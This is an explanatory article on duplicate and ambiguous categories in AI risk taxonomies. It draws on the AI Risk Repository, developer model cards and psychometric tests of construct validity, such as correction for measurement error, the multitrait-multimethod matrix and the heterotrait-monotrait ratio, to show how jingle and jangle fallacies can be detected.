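# Duplicate and ambiguous categories in AI risk taxonomies, and how to consolidate them

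## What are jingle and jangle fallacies, and how do they arise with AI risks?

An AI risk taxonomy is a structured list of the harms that artificial intelligence might cause, with a label and usually a definition for each category. Researchers, companies and public bodies have published dozens of them without a shared vocabulary. In one framework, for example, "privacy" refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, while in another it refers to people's freedom from government surveillance. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database of risks drawn from published taxonomies, cites this pair as a case of one name for two very different risks.

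The difference matters when someone has to act on the category. A developer can reduce leakage by removing personal data from the training material or by filtering the model's output. Neither step helps a person whom the police track with face recognition, because the system is working as its operator intends and the remedy lies mostly in law. An auditor who reads that a company "addresses privacy risks" cannot tell which of the two problems it has addressed. Slattery and colleagues separate them in their own scheme, putting leakage under "Privacy and security" and malicious surveillance under "Malicious actors and misuse", which also covers disinformation campaigns.

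### The two fallacies and their origin

Psychologists have argued about this kind of confusion for more than a century. Nobody can directly observe much of what they study, such as intelligence or conscientiousness. They call such an attribute a construct and infer it from a measure, which is any procedure that turns observations into a score, such as a questionnaire. In AI, a model's harmfulness is a construct, and a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers) is a measure of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because the attributes behind a benchmark are abstract and have no definite metric.

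The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two things differ because their names differ. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate both with personality questionnaires. Two questionnaires are both labeled "orderliness", but one contains the statement "I do unexpected things" and the other "I can never find anything". A person can be spontaneous without losing things, so a researcher who pools the two sets of scores commits the jingle fallacy. Their example of the jangle fallacy is "grit" and "conscientiousness", two labels that researchers attach to the same sort of statement, such as "I finish whatever I begin."

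Strictly, the fallacy is the mistaken assumption about what the labels mean, not the labelling itself. Two frameworks can use "privacy" in different senses without causing problems until someone treats the two entries as the same. But many psychologists use "jingle" and "jangle" for the ambiguous labelling.

Sources disagree about who introduced the terms, and some credit both to the American psychologist Truman Kelley. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) give the most precise attribution in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*. They trace the jingle fallacy to page 14 of Edward Thorndike's 1904 textbook on mental and social measurement, and the jangle fallacy to page 64 of Kelley's *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), where Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement". Hartman (2026), in *Beyond redundancy*,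 divides the credit in the same way. Kelley therefore completed the pair, which may be why he so often gets credit for both terms.

Thorndike may not have been the first to use "jingle" either. In *Can We Refrain from Jingle Fallacies for a Minuet?* (2018), a post for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, Robinson cites Thorndike's book alongside an older one, Aikins's *The principles of logic* (1904), a textbook first copyrighted in 1902. Robinson doesn't quote Aikins, so the citation only suggests that Aikins may have used the term earlier. Crediting Thorndike with "jingle" and Kelley with "jangle" remains the best-supported answer.

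The psychologist Jack Block wrote in 1995 that both errors "waste scientific time", in a passage that Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) reprints. A jingle makes researchers believe they agree when they do not. A jangle leads them to reinvent under a new label what others have already studied, and to miss the earlier findings.

### Why names multiply, and what evidence separates them

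Construct proliferation is the growth in named constructs beyond the number that researchers can distinguish using theory and evidence. It is common in psychology. Wulff and Mata report that PsycTests, the American Psychological Association's test database, contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, barely more than one measure per construct on average, and that most of them are rarely used.

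Hartman gives an example from one field. Questionnaires on job satisfaction include the statement "All in all, I am satisfied with my job", those on work engagement include "I am enthusiastic about my job", and those on work passion include "My work is a passion for me". Yet each construct has its own literature and theoretical emphasis. Hartman partly blames academic incentives, since journals reward novelty while managers who might use the constructs want a few simple ones. *What are we really measuring?* adds that research traditions have their own terms for similar things and that specialists in neighboring subfields often do not communicate.

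No one has shown that the same causes operate among people who write AI risk taxonomies, but the conditions look similar. For example, security engineers study leakage of training data, while lawyers and civil-liberties groups have long worked on state surveillance. All of them used the word "privacy" for their concerns before anyone tried to put those concerns in one table.

To find out whether two names stand for one construct, psychologists collect evidence of construct validity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that early testers called a test valid for whatever it predicted. That works when there is an outcome to predict, but some attributes have no single outcome, and in 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity for these. On the modern view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself. An interpretation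 can fail mainly because the test leaves out part of the construct or because the scores depend on something else. A privacy benchmark would have the first defect if it tested only for leaked telephone numbers, and the second if a model could earn a high score by refusing to answer anything. Both defects can lead to jingles, because two tests with the same name can leave out different parts of the construct or be affected by different unrelated factors.

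Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same construct agree. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports a clear lack of it between two widely used tests labeled "reading comprehension", one from the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test and the other the Nelson-Denny Reading Test. The correlation between readers' scores on the two tests, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.21 in one investigation and 0.15 in another. All the readers were of average skill or better, and a narrow range of skill lowers correlations, but these figures are still very low for two tests with the same label.

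Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. A high correlation between the measures suggests that they can't. Hartman cites a 2002 meta-analysis of commitment to an employer, which separated affective commitment (staying out of attachment) from normative commitment (staying out of a sense of duty). The two correlated at about 0.63, which is high enough to raise doubt that they are separate constructs but too low to show that they are one. Such evidence often shows only how much two constructs overlap, so whether to treat them as one is a matter of judgement.

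Besides the correlation between two scores, researchers can also compare how each construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the pattern of relations that a construct should have with other constructs and with things one can observe. If grit and conscientiousness were distinct, each should predict something that the other does not, or respond differently to the same intervention. If they have the same relations to everything else, the second name adds little. One could sketch such a network for an AI construct such as a model's harmfulness, which should fall after safety training, rise when a user finds a way around the safeguards, and bear some relation to reports of misuse. A score that did none of this would be a poor measure of harmfulness, even if it were labeled "harmfulness".

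The comparison with psychology does not fit every AI risk equally well. Harmfulness is an attribute of a model, so researchers can score many models on it. "Power centralization", another category in the repository, concerns what may happen to a society, and there is no set of comparable societies to test. Slattery and colleagues say only that the ambiguity of AI risk terms is "akin to" the jingle and jangle fallacies.

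### Hazard, risk, harm and incident

Many apparent duplicates in AI taxonomies arise because different stages of one causal chain are listed side by side, a problem with no close counterpart in personality research. Safety engineers have separate words for these stages. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the chance that harm will follow with how severe it would be. Harm is the injury or loss itself, and an incident is a particular event in which harm occurred or nearly did.

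For example, an employer that used to hire mostly men might buy a program to rank job applicants, which its makers trained on the employer's past decisions. The biased training data are the hazard. The risk is discrimination, since the program may rank women below equally qualified men. A woman who loses a job offer for this reason suffers the harm, and her case against the employer documents an incident.

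Suppose one taxonomy lists "biased training data", a second "discrimination" and a third "loss of employment opportunities". These categories should stay separate, even though the same hiring story can appear under each and make them look like a jangle, three names for one thing. Each category also covers other cases. Biased data can make a speech recogniser fail for speakers with a regional accent, with no employer involved. An employer can discriminate on purpose with a program trained on impeccable data. An applicant can lose an offer because a chatbot invented a criminal record. A merged category would hide which of these risks an organisation had guarded against, and a team that had only cleaned its training data might mark all three as addressed.

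The same confusion produces jingle fallacies. "Bias" can mean a statistical property of a dataset in one list and the unfair treatment of a person in another. "Discrimination" can also be ambiguous between an act and a harm, since many people regard unfair treatment as a harm in itself, whether or not anyone loses a job because of it.

Slattery and colleagues deal with part of this by classifying each risk twice. One scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other sorts risks by domain, such as misinformation or socioeconomic harm. The separation is incomplete because the domain scheme covers hazards as well as harms. It includes both a property of a system, "lack of transparency or interpretability", and a consequence, "environmental harm". The category "unequal performance across groups"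 covers most of the hiring chain, from biased training data to unequal outcomes and the alienation of users. Some of the source taxonomies defined risks even more loosely. One listed "governance - regulation" as a risk without describing how regulation posed one, and Slattery and colleagues discarded the entry.

### Label, definition, and test or record

Two categories can be duplicates, or only appear to be, in their labels, their definitions, or the tests or incident records used to represent them in practice. A match at one of these levels does not guarantee a match at the next.

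The label "privacy" is a jingle because the two entries that use it describe different risks. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" are a jangle because both words refer to a model's confident false statements. "Hallucination" is the usual word among developers, while the US standards agency NIST chose "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. Both cases are easy to spot by reading the definitions.

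Definitions can also mislead. The repository's descriptions of its security vulnerabilities category and its fraud and scams category both contain the words "manipulation" and "behavior". In the security category, an attacker manipulates an AI system into behaving unsafely, while in the fraud category, a person uses an AI system to manipulate other people's beliefs or behaviour. A hurried reader, or a program that matches definitions by their vocabulary, could commit a jingle fallacy by assuming that the shared words describe the same problem.

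The jangle at this level involves two other categories from the repository. One, under misuse, covers the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The other, under system safety, covers AI that possesses dangerous capabilities. The first definition starts from a human act and the second from a property of the system. Both cover a criminal group that uses a capable model to write malware, because the definition of dangerous capabilities names cyber-offence and allows for malicious human actors. The overlap is partial, since a dangerous capability that nobody has misused belongs only to the system-safety category. Counting the two as wholly separate risks would still be an error wherever they describe the same case.

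People comparing taxonomies rarely inspect the tests and records, which are the level furthest from the taxonomy's text. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a finding by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated target. Two such metrics can share the name "fairness" and a definition yet measure different things. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) makes the same point about "bias". It examines 17 papers that measure social attributes through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Of the 17, 11 established discriminant validity only in part and 6 not at all. Two papers that both report a measure of "bias" may therefore be measuring different mixtures of bias and irrelevant influences. *The Proxy Presumption* calls this a jangle and cites Kelley, but one name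 for different things is a jingle by the definitions of Thorndike and Kelley.

To illustrate the jangle fallacy, suppose one developer reports a score for "toxicity" and another for "harmful content", and both scores come from sending a model nearly the same abusive requests and counting how often it refuses. A buyer who sees both scores on a safety report will think the model has passed two different tests, although the tests are nearly identical. Similarly, if a cloned-voice phone call to voters is listed under "fraud" in one incident database and under "disinformation" in another, an analyst who adds up the two databases will count the call as two incidents.

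## How many AI risk taxonomies are there, and how far do they overlap?

Nobody has a complete count of AI risk taxonomies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents a taxonomy for auditors, puts the number in the dozens. The closest to a complete count is the AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues compiled from existing taxonomies. Its purpose is to collect risks, not to count duplicates, but it is large enough to show how often taxonomies cover the same subjects.

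### The AI Risk Repository as a census

The Repository more than doubled in size in sixteen months. The first version, from August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three later releases, which added 13, 9 and 9 documents. By April 2025 there were 1,612 entries from 65 documents, and the journal article of March 2026 gives 1,725 from 74. The index on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site listed no newer version in August 2026, and *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (October 2026) cites the same totals as the journal article.

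To find the first 43 documents, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on April 4, 2024. A document had to mention AI and contain both a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". Together with citation searches and expert suggestions, these searches produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of them, using software that put the most likely candidates first based on the reviewers' earlier decisions. They stopped when, among other conditions, 50 records in a row were irrelevant, which left 9,343 unread. The team then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. People later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

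The figure of 74 is a minimum, because Slattery and colleagues left out taxonomies that cover only one sector, one place, one kind of risk or one specific tool, as well as anything not in English. They added the rule about one kind of risk after registering their protocol. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* names several works that such a rule would exclude, including a taxonomy of AI privacy risks and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Coverage of recent work is also less systematic, since Slattery and colleagues included taxonomies published after April 2024 only if somebody recommended them.

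Of the 74 documents, 93% appeared after 2020, and just over a third are preprints. The documents cover an average of 8 of the Repository's 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three quarters mention some failure or limitation of AI systems, and about as many mention socioeconomic or environmental harm. Only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and two documents (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems.

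These figures show how much each taxonomy covers, but not how much any two overlap. We can estimate the overlap from the April 2025 version, for which Slattery and colleagues give the share of documents that mention each subdomain, from 63% for unfair discrimination down to 3% for AI welfare. Squaring a share gives roughly the chance that two random documents both mention that subdomain. The 24 squares add up to about 3.6, so an average pair of taxonomies has three or four subdomains in common, out of the eight or nine that each one covers. The two may still define a subject they have in common differently.

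Some of the published percentages are inconsistent. The article attributes both 38% and 37% of risks to human decisions in different passages, and the supplement's table supports 38%. The introduction gives the share of risks with an unclear or mixed cause as 21%, but the table gives 20%. The supplement also lists 46 of the 74 documents as mentioning risks that arise before deployment and gives this as 59%, but 46 out of 74 is 62%. These differences don't affect the general picture, but anyone quoting the figures should take them from the tables and recalculate the percentages.

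### Why 1,725 entries are not 1,725 different risks

Slattery and colleagues' database very likely contains duplicates, although at one point they call its entries "1,725 distinct risks". They copied each risk as its source presented it, and they describe no step for removing duplicates. If ten taxonomies list discrimination, the database has at least ten entries for it.

Some entries may have been removed. The December 2025 announcement reported about 200 new categories, but the total rose by only 113 between the April 2025 version and the journal article. Neither text mentions deletions, and the announcement may have been imprecise.

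The database also lists a category and its subcategories as separate entries. A taxonomy with a heading "privacy risks" and an item below it about leaking sensitive information contributes two entries, although the heading includes the item. Some of the source documents are successive versions of the same work. Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published related taxonomies of language-model risks in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and all three are in the database. In the database's April 2025 version, the 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains. Anyone who measures how widely experts recognise a risk by counting the documents that mention it will therefore count this team up to three times.

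The team could not classify 245 of the 1,725 entries by cause. It found too little information in 136 and rejected 87 because they did not fit its definition of a risk. The other 22 may be entries it describes as too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions".

Slattery and colleagues assigned 1,506 entries to the 24 subdomains, an average of about 63 each, but the distribution is very uneven. In the April 2025 version, "lack of capability or robustness" had 9% of the coded entries, well over a hundred, while AI welfare had less than 1%. The subdomains are broad, so the entries within one are not all copies of the same risk. The subdomain for fraud and scams, for example, includes plagiarism, blackmail and humiliating sexual images, which are too different to merge. The number of different risks in the database must be well above 24 and well below 1,725, and the published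 counts do not narrow it further.

### What developers list, and what goes wrong

A second large collection, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), did have its duplicates removed. It gathered risks from model cards, the documents in which developers can describe the AI models they share on the site Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards from July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Nearly 53,000 of the sections were the site's unfilled template.

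The cards with real content contained 37,401 mentions of risks. Rao and colleagues kept one card from each set of copies, which left 2,672 cards, and used the language model GPT-4o to extract every risk as a short phrase. Removing repeated phrases left 3,588 mentions. Software caught only some of the near-duplicates, so one author went through each category by hand and a second checked the deletions. This manual review removed a fifth of the remaining mentions, leaving 2,863.

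The Repository might not shrink by the same proportion, because developers copy one another's cards wholesale, while taxonomy writers usually use their own words. Rao and colleagues also kept variants that named a specific model or dataset, so their final list still includes many versions of the same general problem. But they had to read the entries to count the distinct ones, and no one has reported doing this for the Repository.

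They then used the Repository's seven domains to sort the developers' mentions, the Repository's entries and 869 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. In the table below, the researchers' figures in the first two rows are those of Slattery and colleagues for April 2025, and all the others come from Rao and colleagues.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
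|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 15% | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 26% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers write mostly about bias and technical failure, which they can observe when they test a model. Researchers focus much more on effects on society. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook misuse and misinformation, and especially fraud and manipulation, which make up 15% of the incidents.

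The evidence for a blind spot is stronger for developers than for researchers. A taxonomy lists fraud once, however many frauds occur, so fraud's share of entries isn't meant to match its share of incidents. News coverage is also biased towards sudden harms with an identifiable victim over slow ones such as rising inequality, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. The developers' column, however, counts all 37,401 mentions, including copies, so a few popular cards that others reuse can dominate it.

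The sorting is also uncertain in the domains that matter most to this comparison. GPT-4o assigned the incidents to domains, and when Rao and colleagues tested it on Repository entries that people had already classified, its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time. The most disagreements were over entries that the model put under misuse, followed by those it put under misinformation. Rao and colleagues argue that many of these were not mistakes, because the domains overlap and an entry can reasonably go in either. If so, the size of the gap between researchers' lists and real incidents depends partly on where one draws the line between the two domains.

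### Misinformation in four taxonomies

Almost every general taxonomy covers false and manipulative content, so it is a good theme for comparing individual categories. The comparison here uses the Repository's own scheme and three of its source documents. The first is the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues. The second is Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of how AI becomes dangerous, which sorts cases by timing and cause. The third is a survey of language-model risks by Wang and colleagues, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative summarises as dividing the risks into inherent risks and malicious use.

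| Category | Closest category in the Repository | What each covers | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger: "Disseminating false or misleading information" | "False or misleading information" | Both cover a model that gives out falsehoods without anyone intending it | Duplicate |
| Weidinger: "Making disinformation cheaper and more effective" | "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" | The Repository's category adds surveillance and censorship | Part-whole |
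| Yampolskiy: post-deployment, "on purpose" | "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" | Both cover fake news made with a chatbot for political gain. Yampolskiy's also covers deliberate cyberattacks, but not a system designed for censorship from the start | Overlap |
| Wang: "malicious use" | "Malicious actors and misuse" | Wang's lists toxicity and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), which the Repository puts in other domains | Same name only |

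The categories in the first row match because Slattery and colleagues built their domain scheme by extending Weidinger's, so the match is not evidence that independent authors tend to arrive at the same category. In the second row, they combined two of Weidinger's categories, disinformation and "illegitimate surveillance and censorship". A company that reports work on the combined category may have worked on only one of the two.

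The last row is a jingle (one name for two different categories) that could mislead a hurried reader. Someone who knows the Repository would look for disinformation under Wang's "malicious use" but find toxicity and jailbreaking. The summary mentions hallucinations, but lists them among the inherent risks.

Even within one scheme, the boundary between accident and intent is hard to maintain. The Repository's definition of "False or misleading information" refers to AI systems that spread falsehoods "inadvertently". Yet in the April 2025 version, Slattery and colleagues classified 10% of the entries in that category as intentional. They note that AI-generated disinformation fits two of their domains, so they put each such entry in whichever seemed more relevant. A single reviewer made most of these choices, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same ones.

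Published comparisons are often looser than the table above. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) derives a taxonomy from Reddit discussions and marks each of the Repository's subdomains as covered, partially covered or not covered by that taxonomy. It marks "Exposure to toxic content" as covered and lists "Misleading Content, Media Manipulation, and Deception" among the matching categories. But the Repository defines toxic content mainly as material such as hate speech, violence and pornography, and has a separate domain for misleading content. "Competitive dynamics", which is about developers and states racing one another, is partially matched to "Misleading AI Capabilities and Vendor Hype". Exaggerated advertising may be a symptom of a race, but it is a different problem. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "covered" whether two categories are duplicates or only loosely related.

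Labels can change even when someone is only describing a taxonomy. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists the Repository's seven domains as including "fairness and bias", "economic impact" and "societal well-being". None of these is the name of a domain in the Repository, and the list has no counterpart to the Repository's "Malicious actors and misuse" domain. A reader who collected taxonomies from secondary descriptions could easily count the same one twice.

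### Why taxonomies multiply

Authors give several reasons for writing a new taxonomy, and the best documented is to reach a different audience. Rao and colleagues report that Abercrombie and colleagues wrote theirs in 2024 for the general public, arguing that earlier ones served researchers and policymakers. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* is meant for auditors. It criticizes the Repository for cataloguing risks without showing how to measure them, and it links its own categories to individual tests. Both taxonomies were written for a purpose that existing lists did not serve, but that doesn't show that all their categories needed new names.

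Another documented reason is that taxonomies cover different types of AI system. Among the Repository's 74 documents, 13 deal with large language models, 10 with generative AI, 8 with general-purpose AI and 4 with artificial general intelligence, while 27 do not define the type. The newest additions include taxonomies for robots, chatbots and AI systems that carry out scientific research. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) proposes 15 categories for AI agents in the workplace, on the grounds that ten earlier classifications were not designed for the risks that arise there.

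How well such a claim holds up depends on what the new categories are compared with. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* compares its categories with one another and reports that their definitions have an average similarity of only 0.24, on a scale where identical texts score 1. This is evidence against duplicates within the taxonomy, but it doesn't show whether "overreliance" in an office is a different risk from "overreliance" in general.

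Public bodies also write taxonomies for their own legal and policy purposes. The British government wrote one of the Repository's source documents to inform the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and NIST and a Chinese standards committee produced others. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* puts regulatory and standards frameworks in a separate group. Differences between legal systems may force public bodies to use different categories, but that is only a plausible guess, since a regulator could also adopt an existing list and add references to its own law.

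Taxonomies differ partly because they start from different material. Two of the documents added in December 2025 derive their categories from incidents (499 in one, 135 in the other), and *Move Fast and Mend Things* starts from what Reddit users say. Many taxonomies also start without agreed definitions. Slattery and colleagues found that only eight of the 65 documents in the Repository in April 2025 explicitly defined "risk", and those definitions varied. One defined it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and several others combined the probability of harm with its severity. Twenty-five documents did not describe their method in any detail. People who work this way probably sometimes rename a risk that others have already described, but nobody has traced how often this happens.

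The claim that academic rewards for novelty drive the growth is conjecture. Hartman made that argument about management research, and it probably applies to AI research too, since a new taxonomy is easier to publish than a revision of someone else's. Slattery and colleagues found that few taxonomies describe any process for revising them. This fits the argument, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the field is young and moves too fast for anyone to maintain old lists. There is also evidence of reuse. Rao and colleagues sorted their catalogue with two existing taxonomies, and the 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues had more than 1,100 citations by 2025. The Repository does not show how common reuse is, because it excludes documents that apply an existing taxonomy without proposing a new one.

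## How do psychologists test whether two constructs are one?

Psychologists have produced duplicate names for much longer than AI researchers have, and have documented them better. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) searched the PsycTests database and found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". The title refers to a joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes and don't want to use anyone else's.

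These counts show how common shared names are, but not how many of them are jingles. The 15 job satisfaction scales might all measure the same attitude. Conversely, two studies that cite the same scale may have used different questions, because researchers often drop or reword some of them, and many don't report the changes.

The best-known disputes are about possible jangles. One is over grit, which Angela Duckworth and colleagues introduced in 2007 as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and which critics consider a new name for conscientiousness. *Much ado about grit* (Credé et al., 2017) pooled 584 results from 88 samples with 66,807 people. *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity* (Rönkkö and Cho, 2022) reports that the correlation between grit and conscientiousness was 0.66 in the raw scores and 0.84 after a correction for measurement error. The pooled data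 also did not confirm that grit is a single higher-order trait with several components. So grit may partly duplicate conscientiousness, and the label may also group things that don't belong together.

The other dispute is over whether work engagement (energy and absorption in one's work) is anything more than a lack of its near-opposite, burnout (exhaustion and cynicism about one's work). *Job Burnout and Employee Engagement* (Cole, Walter and colleagues, 2012) pooled 50 samples from 37 studies and found that the components of the two constructs were highly correlated and that both constructs had similar relations to other variables. *Not if, but how they differ*, a later meta-analysis, argues that the two are distinct. It puts both into one statistical model with their presumed causes, which accounts for their overlap and shows what is related to each one separately.

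### Correcting for measurement error

Part of any score is random error, as when a person misreads a question or answers on a bad day. The errors on one questionnaire are unrelated to those on another, so they pull the correlation between the two towards zero. Two measures of the same construct will therefore correlate at less than 1, and may look like measures of different constructs.

The standard correction uses each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that is not due to error:

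corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two questionnaires correlate at 0.70 and have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.75. The corrected correlation is 0.70 / √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.70 / 0.775 = 0.90. Questionnaires with these reliabilities could not correlate at more than about 0.775 even if they measured exactly the same thing, and 0.70 is 90% of that maximum.

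Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *Read my lips*, think uncorrected error is the main reason redundant constructs survive in industrial and organizational psychology, the study of people at work. They argue that researchers can usually write a definition that sounds new, but few run studies to test whether the data support the distinction.

The corrected figure depends on which errors the researcher counts. Most studies question people once and estimate reliability from how well the answers to different questions agree, usually with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. This misses errors caused by something that affects a whole sitting, such as a bad mood. These errors can raise or lower the correlation between two questionnaires, and to account for them researchers have to question the same people at least twice, preferably with two parallel versions of each questionnaire. Bowling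 and colleagues recommend the work of Le, Schmidt and colleagues as a model. In a 2010 paper on the empirical redundancy of constructs, Le and colleagues put the correlation between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer at 0.91 and concluded that the two were hard to tell apart. Mathieu and Farr had found a correlation of 0.78 for the same pair in 1991 and saw no problem.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

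A correlation can also overstate how closely two constructs are related. If people fill in two questionnaires about themselves, those who like to present themselves well will do so on both, which raises the correlation even if the constructs are unrelated. Correcting for random error makes this worse because it scales up the whole correlation, including the part that comes from using the same method for both.

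In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several constructs with several methods and comparing all the correlations. The invented example below has three constructs (persistence, diligence and sociability), each measured by a self-report questionnaire and by a colleague's rating. The bold figures are correlations between two measures of the same construct.

| | Persistence (self) | Diligence (self) | Sociability (self) | Persistence (colleague) | Diligence (colleague) |
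|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligence (self) | 0.68 | | | | |
| Sociability (self) | 0.25 | 0.20 | | | |
| Persistence (colleague) | **0.50** | 0.49 | 0.10 | | |
| Diligence (colleague) | 0.47 | **0.48** | 0.09 | 0.65 | |
| Sociability (colleague) | 0.12 | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The bold figures range from 0.48 to 0.55, so people and their colleagues agree moderately well about all three constructs, which is evidence of convergent validity. If the figure for persistence had been close to zero, the two measures called "persistence" would probably be a jingle.

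The next step is to compare the bold figures with the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods. The bold figure for sociability is 0.55, and none of these correlations involving sociability is above 0.12. Diligence does much worse, because people's own ratings of it correlate at 0.48 with their colleagues' ratings of diligence but at 0.49 with their colleagues' ratings of persistence.

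Campbell and Fiske also wanted the bold figures to be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Sociability passes again, since 0.55 is well above 0.25. Persistence and diligence fail, because they correlate at 0.68 in the self-reports and 0.65 in the colleagues' ratings. The same two constructs correlate at only 0.47 and 0.49 when each is measured by a different method, and the difference shows how much a shared method adds to the correlation.

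Finally, the three constructs should show a similar pattern of correlations within each method. They do here, since in both methods persistence and diligence correlate strongly with each other and weakly with sociability. The strong correlation between persistence and diligence is therefore not a result of how people describe themselves.

We can estimate the correlation between persistence and diligence without the effects of method if we assume that people's errors about themselves are unrelated to their colleagues' errors. Dividing √(0.47 × 0.49) by √(0.50 × 0.48) gives 0.98. On these figures, persistence and diligence are a jangle. A researcher with only the uncorrected self-reports would have seen a correlation of 0.68 and might have kept both names.

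The method takes a lot of work because researchers have to find a second way of measuring every construct and apply it to the same people. Wulff and Mata note that such studies have been rare and cover few constructs. In Rönkkö and Cho's review of articles from 2013 to 2016, one of the 73 articles in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* that assessed discriminant validity used a multitrait-multimethod matrix, and none of the 27 in the *Academy of Management Journal* did.

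### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Most researchers have answers from one questionnaire session and want a test that works on those. Jörg Henseler and colleagues introduced such a test, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, in marketing research in 2015. It is based on the idea that if two questionnaires measure the same thing, a question from one should correlate about as strongly with the questions in the other as with the other questions in its own.

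ratio = mean correlation between questions from different questionnaires / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

If items from different questionnaires have a mean correlation of 0.56, and items within each questionnaire have mean correlations of 0.64 and 0.70, the ratio is 0.56 / √(0.64 × 0.70) = 0.56 / 0.67 = 0.84. A ratio near 1 suggests a jangle, meaning one construct under two names. Henseler and colleagues suggested cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.90, so this pair would narrowly pass as two constructs.

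Unlike Campbell and Fiske's matrix, which its name recalls, the ratio needs only one method and can't separate the effect of a shared method from that of a shared construct. Rönkkö and Cho proved that the ratio is algebraically the same as the ordinary correction for measurement error, with a version of Cronbach's alpha as the reliability.

The ratio also assumes that all the questions measure their construct about equally well. Rönkkö and Cho simulated questionnaires with three questions each, one closely tied to the construct, one moderately and one only loosely. With 250 respondents and a true correlation of 0.80, the ratio averaged 0.88. With a true correlation of 0.90, it averaged 0.99, so a researcher would have concluded that two distinguishable constructs were the same.

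### Comparing one factor with two

Confirmatory factor analysis can allow for some questions being better measures than others. A factor is an unobserved variable in a statistical model that explains why answers to certain questions correlate. The researcher specifies which questions belong to which factor, and software estimates how strongly each question is related to its factor and how strongly the factors correlate. The correlation between factors is already free of the random error in individual questions.

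To test for a jangle, the researcher fits two models to the same answers. In one, the grit questions depend on one factor and the conscientiousness questions on another. In the other, all the questions depend on a single factor. A chi-square value measures how far the correlations implied by each model depart from those in the data. The two-factor model always fits at least as well because it has more free parameters. If its chi-square is lower by more than 3.84, the improvement is larger than chance would produce in 95% of samples from a population with one factor. This threshold applies when the models differ by one free parameter, as they do with only two constructs.

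The most common approach in Rönkkö and Cho's review was to compare a model with one in which some factors were merged. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 43 of the 73 articles did this. But the comparison only shows whether two factors are perfectly correlated, which few people need to know. With enough respondents, the test will favor two factors even if they correlate at 0.98, and researchers have reported such factors as distinct constructs.

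In *Tackling the Problem of Construct Proliferation* (2016), Shaffer, DeGeest and Li recommended a different index of fit and counted two factors as separate only if the index improved by more than 0.002. Rönkkö and Cho showed that this amounts to the same chi-square test with a different threshold. In their simulations with 250 or more respondents, this method wrongly indicated a perfect correlation more often than the ordinary test did.

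They recommend instead looking at the correlation between the factors and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For a positive correlation, the upper end of the interval determines how serious the problem is. Below 0.8, there is no evidence of a problem. From 0.8 to 0.9 the problem is marginal, from 0.9 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above it is severe, because the two constructs are indistinguishable in the data.

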